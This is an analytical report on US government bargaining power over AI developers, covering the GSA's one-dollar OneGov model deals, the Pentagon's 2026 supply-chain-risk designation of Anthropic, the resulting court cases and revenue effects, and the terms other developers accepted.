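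Congress had not approved any of the $102.5 billion by mid-October. The administration had put it in a $350 billion package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The House had passed a budget resolution with room for $60 billion, largely for munitions and the costs of active conflicts, but the Senate had not acted, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) reported that the government was running on stopgap funding at the time.

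Senators moved some of the requested items into the regular defense budget, but at much lower levels. Their bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, compared with the $53.6 billion the Pentagon requested. House appropriators called the reconciliation strategy "risky and uncoordinated". Emil Michael has said that if Congress refuses the money, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, but he did not say the same about computing centers.

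Recent changes to purchasing rules have mixed effects on leverage. An executive order of April 2025 told the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and to use flexible agreements, such as other transactions (OTs), more often. In October 2026 Hegseth asked officials to identify existing rules that keep new contractors out and that he could change without Congress. More bidders should make each supplier easier to replace, but a stronger preference for commercial products also means the Pentagon buys more from companies whose main customers are elsewhere.

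The Pentagon is also trying to buy as one customer. In its budget request, it criticizes scattered purchases of computing hardware and promises a joint approach that "maximizes federal buying power". Hegseth aims to create an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 1, 2027, with its own authority to buy autonomous systems and coordinate spending across the services. A drone maker that now sells separately to the Army and the Navy might then have to satisfy only one buyer. The change would matter much less to OpenAI or Google, because even the military's combined orders for their models would provide only a small share of their revenue.

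## What the one-dollar federal deals gave each side

GSA already tries to buy software for civilian agencies as a single customer. It launched OneGov in April 2025 so that agencies would stop negotiating separate contracts for the same products, often at different prices. That August it announced deals that gave any agency ChatGPT or Claude for $1 and Gemini for 47 cents. Those prices could reflect strong buying power, or they could be introductory offers to customers the companies hope to keep.

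### The August 2025 offers

| Product | Price per agency | Who could order | Length announced | What it included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | Executive branch | One year | 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models, training |
| Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 | All three branches | Up to one year | New models as they came out, technical support |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 | Federal agencies | Through 2026 | Search, image and video generation, NotebookLM, AI agents |

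OpenAI made the first one-dollar offer, which GSA (2025) announced on August 6. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) described it as open to the executive branch. Six days later, Anthropic matched the price and included Congress and the courts, according to GSA (2025). Google undercut both on August 21. xAI then offered Grok for 42 cents for 18 months, according to FedScoop's *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*.

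The published conditions were light. OpenAI promised not to train its models on agency data, a promise it had already made to business customers. Executive agencies ordered from GSA's schedule, while Congress and the courts had to use their own contracts. GSA's announcements don't mention any change to the developers' usage policies, so the government seems to have got a very low price but no new say over how it could use the models.

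Before the $1 deal, ChatGPT Enterprise cost agencies $191 per user a year through the GSA schedule, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price, an agency with 5,000 users would have paid $955,000 a year for what it could now get for $1.

### Why a developer would sell for a dollar

One explanation is that GSA could offer developers millions of potential users and the prestige of serving the government. Constellation Research's *LLMs on sale* (2025) argued that the risk of bad publicity also gave GSA leverage, and predicted headlines accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of gouging the government when the offers ended.

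The other explanation is switching costs. In "Markets with Consumer Switching Costs" (1987), the economist Paul Klemperer showed why sellers may compete fiercely for new customers and charge them more once switching has become expensive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that any developer can serve a user for $100 a year, and that moving a user to a rival after the first year costs the agency $95. A rival would charge $100 in the second year, so the current supplier can charge up to $195 before the agency leaves. Every developer expects that $95 profit, so competition pushes the first-year price down to $5. The agency pays $200 over the two years, the same as if switching were free.

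In this example, the agency loses bargaining power but no money. In the second year, its supplier can take the $95 as a higher price or as terms the agency dislikes, including limits on how the agency uses the model. If the agency wants a say over those limits, it should ask for one before its staff start using the product.

At $1 per agency, the government also had almost no payment to withhold. Serving the users cost more than the agencies paid, so the direct loss to a developer from losing its deal, R, was probably negative, meaning it would have saved money that year. The government's leverage therefore came from what the developer hoped to gain later, or from benefits other than revenue.

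Tillipman expects habit to matter more than technical barriers. She said she would "weep" if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her own projects, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). In a paper on the deals, she wrote that agencies' leverage "will not survive renewal" and urged them to secure their terms before then. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Transportation Department, thought the developers wanted agencies to build workflows they couldn't afford to undo.

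But the offers could also make switching easier. An agency could order ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for less than $3 in total, and staff who have used all three should find it easier to give one up. An agency that gave its staff only ChatGPT doesn't get this benefit.

### The Ask Sage protest

Ask Sage, whose software gives agencies access to many companies' models, now had rivals charging one dollar. On August 15, 2025, it protested the OpenAI and Anthropic offers to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears complaints about federal contracts. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reports that the company soon challenged Google's offer too.

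Nicolas Chaillan, Ask Sage's chief executive, argued that federal rules require agencies to pay commercial prices for commercial products, based on catalog or market prices. He also complained that nobody knew what the second year would cost, and that the $1 covered only the user interface, so agencies would pay regular fees to reach the secure models. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) reported a further objection, that the products lacked the necessary security approvals. This objection was fair for ChatGPT Enterprise, which had no FedRAMP approval until 2026, but weaker for Claude for Government, which GSA said already supported work at FedRAMP's High level.

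GSA never had to defend the $1 price. It told GAO that ChatGPT had been listed since June 2024 on a schedule contract held by the reseller Carahsoft, and that the offer only changed the price list. In *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GAO agreed that this was contract administration, which it doesn't review. It makes an exception when a change goes beyond the scope of the original contract, but only an actual or prospective bidder for that contract can bring such a case. Ask Sage didn't qualify because it also sells through Carahsoft, which made it a supplier.

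GAO dismissed the Anthropic protest the same day in almost identical words. Chaillan accused the government of using "exploitative loopholes" to avoid competition, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). He lost without a ruling on whether the prices were lawful. More than 300 other companies sell through the same Carahsoft contract, and most of them would presumably have the same trouble getting GAO to consider a protest.

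The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) calls it "buying-in" when a company bids below cost and hopes to recover its losses through later changes or follow-on contracts. The FAR allows this but requires contracting officers to prevent that recovery, for instance by agreeing on later years' prices at the start. The OpenAI and Anthropic offers ran for one year, with no public price for the following year.

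Antitrust law would probably not have helped Ask Sage either. In Brooke Group (1993), the Supreme Court required a company alleging predatory pricing to show that the price was below cost and that the seller had a real prospect of recouping its losses later. A dollar for a whole agency is very likely below cost. Recouping losses is harder when several developers make the same offer, because any of them can undercut the one that raises its price.

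GSA defends the offers as cheap trials. Lawrence Hale, one of its technology officials, told FedScoop that they let agencies explore new tools at low risk, and that GSA had deliberately limited their length. According to MeriTalk, GSA made some later deals longer than a year because of concerns about what would follow the short-term savings. Emily Murphy, a former GSA administrator, answered the complaint about hidden costs by pointing out that an agency has to pay for integration even if it buys licenses at full price. But an agency may be more willing to start integrating a product that costs a dollar.

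### What the savings figure measures

In September 2026, GSA said its AI agreements had saved about $1.4 billion and expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee. GSA did not explain in the announcement which prices it used. At the old schedule price of $191, giving ChatGPT to all 3.5 million would have cost about $670 million, less than half the claimed savings. GSA may have used higher prices, counted several products per employee or included other discounts.

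Even with the right list price, the calculation can exaggerate the savings. Suppose an agency would have bought 1,000 licenses at $191 each but instead gets 10,000 for $1 in total. Measured against the list price, it saves $1.91 million, but it spends only $191,000 less than it would have. The other 9,000 licenses are worth something, though presumably less than $191 each, since the agency wouldn't have bought them at that price.

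The claimed $1.4 billion in savings is half of what agencies were obligating each year on all contracts labeled as AI. Without the cheap offers, agencies would probably not have spent that much more on chatbots.

The 3.5 million figure measures access, not use. In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, who runs GSA's Office of IT Products, said agencies had placed more than 120 AI orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to the technology. If every order was for a dollar or less, agencies paid around $120 in total. OpenAI told FedScoop it had over 1 million government users, including state and local employees. Even if all were federal, they would be less than a third of the people with access to a OneGov AI product.

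Anthropic has published growth rates but no comparable total. According to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*, the company claims that weekly users of Claude for Government had risen about eightfold since February 2026 and that use across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. The number of users can't be calculated from these rates without the starting figures.

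Developers also sometimes blur the difference between having access to a model and using it. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025) claimed that 10,000 scientists and researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used Claude daily. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) described Claude as available across the laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. Both can be right only if nearly all of them use it every day.

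### What agencies paid after the offers ended

OpenAI's replacement deal, which GSA announced on September 10, 2026, runs for 27 months from October 1. Agencies get 50% off the price of tokens, the small units of text that developers bill by, with no minimum purchase. OpenAI also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. This time GSA attached its own AI terms and conditions.

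A half-price deal can still cost an agency far more than a one-dollar deal. If 10,000 employees each used $10 worth of tokens a month at list price, their agency would pay $600,000 a year after the discount. The bill is also harder to predict. In FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, Forrester analyst Tracy Woo warned that a small group of heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

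Still, OpenAI did not charge agencies the premium that the switching-cost model predicts for customers who are used to a product. Agencies also have some protection because their discount is a percentage off the list price. OpenAI can't easily raise their price without raising it for private customers, who may leave. Being a small customer helps the government here, because OpenAI has less to gain from raising the list price to charge it more. The protection is weaker if large private customers negotiate their own discounts, because OpenAI could then raise the list price and offset the increase for those customers with bigger discounts.

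It is less clear that the federal government got the discount because of its size. OpenAI offers the same 50% discount to state, local and tribal governments, so a small town gets the same discount as a cabinet department. In July 2026 Anthropic gave California state departments 50% off Claude, according to the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026). Three months later it gave the federal government 40% off. The two discounts may apply to different prices, but the federal one doesn't look like a reward for being the world's largest buyer of IT services.

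The cheap offers may have helped agencies in other negotiations. Smeltzer said some agencies had used them to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). She also said prices would "eventually increase".

Google has kept its price at 47 cents. GSA originally described the offer as valid through 2026, but by the summer of 2026 it was due to expire on September 30. Google extended it to November 15 (FedScoop, *Google extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*) and then to February 28, 2027 (FedScoop, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Until then, agencies have an almost free alternative to ChatGPT and Claude. Google may be able to wait longer to make money on Gemini because it sells agencies other products. Executives at Google and Carahsoft said the OneGov savings made possible the Transportation Department's five-year,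 $89 million contract for Google's office software.

On February 27, 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, GSA removed the company from the schedule and from USAi, a free site where agencies test models. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's acquisition service, said he had also terminated Anthropic's OneGov deal, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). Anthropic lost almost no OneGov revenue, since agencies had been paying a dollar each, but it stood to lose later sales to the people who were getting used to Claude.

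On March 26, a federal court in California paused the government's implementation of the order, and GSA put Claude back on the schedule and in its own chat tool (GSA, 2026). The ban had lasted about a month, which was too short to test how badly civilian agencies needed Claude.

The $1 offer was due to end on August 10, according to Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*, but it stayed open through September. Anthropic then extended it to October 31 (FedScoop, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). On October 27, GSA announced the new deal, which took 40% off token prices and had no minimum purchase. A month earlier, an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). The Pentagon was excluding Anthropic while GSA made it easier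 for everyone else to buy from it, so the government's threat to stop buying was never as broad as the president's order suggested.

The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it intended to buy Claude models without competition, according to a Nextgov report cited in The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). An agency normally has to justify such a purchase by arguing that no other supplier can meet its needs. The plan could be a sign of lock-in after a year of cheap access, or the department may have found Claude better for the job.

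Anthropic estimated that its new deal could save the government $1 billion. If that is relative to list prices, the 40% discount implies that agencies would pay $1.5 billion for $2.5 billion of usage. GSA gave no end date, but if the deal lasts as long as OpenAI's, they would pay roughly $670 million a year, or about 1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Because the deal has no minimum purchase, agencies could threaten to stop paying at any time, a threat they didn't have when Claude cost a dollar.

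## What exclusion from defense work cost Anthropic

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, and the government carried out its threat. The dispute is therefore the best evidence so far of what a frontier developer loses by refusing such terms. Anthropic told two courts that the government's actions could reduce its revenue that year by billions of dollars, but its revenue grew almost sixfold over the next eight months.

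### How the talks broke down

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this mostly undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

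In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. From December to early March, Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

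Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its affiliates or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

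Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Agencies acted quickly. The State Department sent an internal message with instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

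On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation lets an agency exclude a supplier from its contracts and from its contractors' work on them. Anthropic received the notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

A leaked internal memo may have helped end the talks. On March 4, The Information reported on the memo, in which Amodei accused OpenAI of sacrificing safeguards and said the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it hadn't given Trump "dictator-style praise". Amodei apologized for the tone the next day, and Michael announced that there was no active negotiation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). On March 9, Anthropic sued over one designation in California and over the other in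 Washington.

### The reasons each side gave

Anthropic defended its limit on surveillance by arguing that lawmakers wrote the existing laws before AI changed what is possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On autonomous weapons, it said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for work in which a mistake could kill people. These objections are partly about the product, and better models might resolve that part. But Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values and purpose, which suggests that a higher contract price would not have changed its mind.

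The Pentagon mainly argued that the military already has to obey the law, and that elected leaders and their appointees should decide what it does within the law. Michael wrote in a four-page memo that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later said he was referring to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike it.

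The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael worried on a podcast that a rogue developer could "poison the model". In the California case, however, the government conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

Michael has since described the disagreement more broadly, saying on November 20 that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker. That doesn't match the court record, in which Anthropic had narrowed its demands to two limits. He may have been describing the company's ordinary commercial terms, or he may think that a limit on autonomous weapons covers much of the software that defense contractors build. If the limit does cover that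 much, then C, the cost of complying, and the value of the concession to the Pentagon were both larger than the phrase "two limits" suggests.

### Why the reach of the ban mattered more than the contract

Government contracts bring in under 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so the size of the threat depended mostly on who else had to stop dealing with the company. The government issued four measures in five days, and they varied widely in reach.

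| Measure | Who had to act | What they had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | All federal agencies | Using Anthropic's technology |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Every company that does business with the military | All commercial activity with Anthropic |
| Designation under section 3252, March 3 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Using Anthropic's products in national security systems |
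| Designation under section 4713, March 3 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Using Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and defense work |

Hegseth's post could have destroyed Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* cited Nvidia, which does business with the military and sells Anthropic the chips it needs to survive. The post also covered Amazon and Google, which handled 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales. If all three had obeyed the post literally, Anthropic would have lost about half its sales and much of its computing capacity, and X, the spillover loss, would have approached the value of the whole business.

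Under the formal designations, a defense contractor can't use Claude to build a system for the Pentagon but can use it to write marketing copy. Amodei read section 3252 this way on March 5, and Microsoft said the same day that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense, according to Bloomberg Government. On this reading, Anthropic loses the business from contractors' defense work and any other business that nervous customers withdraw.

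Those customers had some reason to be nervous. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, advised contractors that Hegseth's post appeared to go beyond the law but that the Pentagon could enforce it informally. They also couldn't rule out the Pentagon threatening to designate other companies just for dealing with Anthropic. At a hearing on March 10, Anthropic's lawyer asked the government to promise no further retaliation before the next one. The Justice Department's lawyer replied, "I'm not prepared to offer any commitments on that issue," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

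Even the narrow version of the exclusion can push a contractor to drop Claude entirely. If engineers use Claude for both civilian and military projects, the company has to work out which code and documents involved it. S&P Global reported that Microsoft, which had built Anthropic's products into services for the Pentagon, told the California court that the obligation created urgent compliance costs. Some contractors might find it cheaper to use a rival's model for everything.

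Hegseth's post could put pressure on Anthropic even if most lawyers thought a court would strike it down, because a large enough loss matters even when it is unlikely. Suppose, hypothetically, that the narrow version would cost a developer $0.3 billion a year in gross profit and the broad version would cost $10 billion. If there is a 95% chance of the narrow version and a 5% chance of the broad one, the expected annual loss is $0.285 billion plus $0.5 billion, or about $0.79 billion. The broad version accounts for nearly two-thirds of that total.

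Hegseth had described something close to the broad version to Amodei at the February 24 meeting, before Anthropic refused. Either the company thought he probably wouldn't go that far, or it was very strongly opposed to complying.

There is another possibility, which the inequality C < p × (R + S + X) leaves out. The inequality assumes that a developer that complies is safe. If q is the chance that the government punishes the developer anyway, the condition becomes

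C < (p − q) × (R + S + X)

When q equals p, the right side is zero, and even a ruinous threat gives the developer no reason to comply. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude in advance, regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this to concede that accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have saved the company. It seems more likely that the lawyers were overstating their case to defend the designation, since Hegseth's ultimatum plainly offered Anthropic a way out. Still, a government that wants its threats to work should make clear that it won't punish a developer that complies.

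### What Anthropic told the courts it was losing

Three Anthropic executives gave written declarations in March. The figures below come from a Reuters summary in The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Recurring revenue means sales a company expects to repeat each year.

| Claimed loss | Amount | Where it falls in the model |
|---|---|---|
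| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million in annual recurring revenue | R |
| All public-sector business expected in 2026, if defense contractors cut ties | Over $500 million in annual recurring revenue | R and X |
| Future sales through a partner that switched models for a Food and Drug Administration project | Over $100 million | X |
| Disrupted talks with financial institutions | About $180 million | X |
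| A contract that a customer paused | $15 million | X |
| A contract that a financial technology company cut from $10 million to $5 million | $5 million | X |
| Total effect on 2026 revenue | "Multiple billions" | R and X |

Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, gave the total and said he had adjusted it for how likely each customer was to take a "maximal reading" of the government's actions. His estimate is therefore already weighted by probability, much like p × X in the model. If every customer had taken the maximal reading, the loss would have been much larger.

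Identifiable deals accounted for little of those billions. The disrupted talks, the paused contract and the reduced one total at most $200 million, assuming they don't overlap and Anthropic lost all of that business for good. The Food and Drug Administration project brings the total to $300million, or 15% of $2 billion, the least that "multiple billions" could mean. The rest was a forecast, or came from customers the executives didn't describe in detail.

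At the March 10 hearing, Anthropic's lawyer added that a financial services company had paused negotiations over a $50 million contract, according to ArcaMax. That contract may have been part of the $180 million. He also gave a wider range for the damage to 2026 revenue, from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions.

These early figures probably overstate the permanent loss. The executives were writing less than two weeks after Hegseth's post, when nobody knew how far the ban went, and a bank that paused its talks in March could have resumed them once that was clearer. The executives also had to show harm serious enough to justify an emergency order. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts, but an inquiry reduces revenue only if the customer then buys less. For comparison, Anthropic had more than 1,500 customers spending at least $100,000 a year at the end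 of 2025.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran Anthropic's public-sector business, said the business's recurring revenue had grown fourfold between December 2025 and January 2026, and that the company expected multiple billions of dollars from it within five years. The business was small but growing fast, so the previous year's revenue understates what Anthropic lost. But projections from a month of fourfold growth are very uncertain, and civilian agencies could buy Claude again by the end of March.

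Anthropic also kept some of S, the strategic value of working with the government. In April it briefed senior officials on its Mythos model, and Amodei and the White House discussed working together. Lin's order cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos around that time. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so the department that had excluded Anthropic apparently still wanted some of its technology.

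By September, Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* points out that this is the company's own estimate, not a sum a court has awarded.

### What the company's growth shows

Anthropic put its run rate (recent revenue scaled to a full year) at $14 billion in February 2026. The rate was almost $20 billion in early March and $81 billion on October 31. Kahn predicted in February that the designation would probably slow the company's growth, but any such effect is hard to see.

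Investors don't seem to have been put off either. When the dispute began, Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, and Axios described all of it as at risk. Rao told the court that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence and make raising money more expensive. In November the company sold shares worth $81.3 billion, the largest initial offering on record. The share price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar securities, about four times its $380 billion valuation in February.

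The exclusion may still have reduced Anthropic's revenue. Its cost is the difference between what Anthropic earned and what it would have earned without the dispute, and nobody can observe the second number. The table below shows what the October run rate would have been without the exclusion, assuming the exclusion reduced it by various amounts. The last column gives the yearly growth from mid-February needed to reach each run rate.

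| Share of revenue lost | Run rate without the dispute | Revenue lost per year | Yearly growth required |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $81 billion | None | 12-fold |
| 5% | $85 billion | $4 billion | 13-fold |
| 10% | $90 billion | $9 billion | 14-fold |
| One-third | $121 billion | $40 billion | 21-fold |

Anthropic said in February that its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years, so 13-fold growth is about as believable as 12-fold. A loss of $4 billion a year, which would fit the executives' "multiple billions", could therefore go unnoticed in the company's results. The run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone, so that loss would equal about two weeks of growth. A loss of one-third is much harder to believe, because without the exclusion the company would have had to grow about twice as fast as in those three years, despite being much larger.

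Anthropic's revenue growth shows that it could thrive under a limited exclusion, but not what would have happened if Nvidia and Amazon had cut it off, which was the most dangerous version of the threat. On March 26, Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation while the case went on. The ban on all commerce had been in place for 27 days by then, and large companies such as Microsoft were already reading the rules more narrowly.

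Anthropic's share price is also a poor measure of what the exclusion cost. On November 20, the day after trading began, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Before the market opened that day, the shares were trading at around $87.63, down from a close of $97.17, according to Freedom Bunker. That fall reduced the company's market value by roughly $125 billion, several hundred times the value of its Pentagon contract. But the price had already dropped from a first-day peak of $115.10, and investors had known about the designation for eight months.

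### OpenAI as a rough comparison

OpenAI sells similar products in the same market and accepted a Pentagon deal on the day Anthropic lost its own. If the exclusion had badly hurt Anthropic, it would probably have fallen behind OpenAI.

Exclusion from defense work did not reduce Anthropic's overall revenue, at least at first. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than doubled, from almost $20 billion in early March to about $46 billion based on its second-quarter revenue. OpenAI's grew by about two-thirds over a slightly longer period, from about $24 billion in March to more than $40 billion in July.

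This comparison has serious flaws. OpenAI is a poor control because the dispute affected it too. It gained Pentagon business and lost some users to a boycott. Customers who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in protest would widen the gap between the two companies and hide Anthropic's losses elsewhere. Anthropic was also growing very fast before the ban, with a run rate that more than doubled between late 2025 and early March, so it might have pulled even further ahead without the dispute.

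Anthropic later faced stronger competition. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, a corporate expense platform, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, has been trying to use Claude less as it develops its own models. These changes came months after the ban and have obvious commercial explanations, so it would be hard to prove that any particular customer left because of the Pentagon.

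### What the courts left of the threat

The two lawsuits had different outcomes because the two laws define supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person", including someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

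The appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao made up the panel and would also decide the full case, according to the order published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon's narrower exclusion therefore stayed in force even after Lin blocked everything else.

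Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She struck down the section 3252 designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on all commerce, which she called a secondary boycott that went beyond the law. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. Michael soon posted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk to the department and the defense industry, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

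He could say so because of the other designation, which the appeals court upheld 2–1 on September 25. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating the product, whatever Anthropic's motive. All frontier developers train their models to refuse some tasks, so the reasoning could apply to any of them.

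The courts also disagreed about what Anthropic had done to provoke the government. Lin thought the government was reacting to the company's public statements. The majority in Washington thought it was reacting to the company's refusal of a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. If Lin is right, another developer that quietly refuses a government demand might lose only its contract, but if the majority is right, even a quiet refusal is enough to bring a designation.

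Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and she objected that a contractor would now have to agree to the defense secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. In the model, the ruling raises p for every supplier, because the Pentagon has less reason to fear that a court will undo its threat. X is smaller than it was on February 27 because the ban on all commerce remains blocked.

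A designation is still worse for a developer than a decision not to renew its contract, which the Pentagon could have made instead. The blog Notice & Comment drew the same contrast after the court heard arguments in May. Anthropic estimated in March that losing Pentagon contracts put over $150 million a year at risk, and that losing defense contractors as well could eliminate more than $500 million in public-sector revenue. The power to control what contractors use may therefore have more than tripled the revenue directly at risk, even without any effect on banks or other private customers.

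It is still unclear which uses of Anthropic's products contractors have to stop. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reported on October 19 that the Pentagon hadn't posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The law firm also said the Pentagon had suggested that contractors can't use Anthropic's products on certain systems even for work outside Pentagon contracts, a restriction that may exceed its authority. A cautious contractor could easily remove more of Anthropic's products than the law requires.

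On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also says the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026). On November 18, the government urged the full court not to take the case, arguing that it raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). The court has apparently not yet decided.

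If Anthropic eventually wins, the Pentagon still won't have to buy Claude. But it would lose the power under section 4713 to make its contractors stop using Claude in their defense work, so any later threat against a developer would have to rely more on the Pentagon's own purchases.

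## What terms other developers accepted

While Anthropic fought its exclusion in court, the Pentagon signed up rival companies. On May 1, 2026, it announced that eight companies would put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). They were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection, a startup that had not yet released a model.

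The companies' concessions are harder to determine because the Pentagon has not published the full contracts. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) was still asking Hegseth whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether he had offered any of them wording he denied Anthropic.

| Company | Date | Permitted uses | Stated exclusions | Who controls safeguards | Later revision | How the terms are known |
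|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | February 23 | "All lawful use" | None published | Not published | None reported | Press report citing a defense official |
| OpenAI | February 27 | "All lawful purposes" | Some surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | OpenAI | Surveillance wording added March 2 | Company's excerpts, redacted contract papers |
| Google | Reported April 28 | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons without human oversight | Google, but it must help adjust them on request | None reported | Press reports only |
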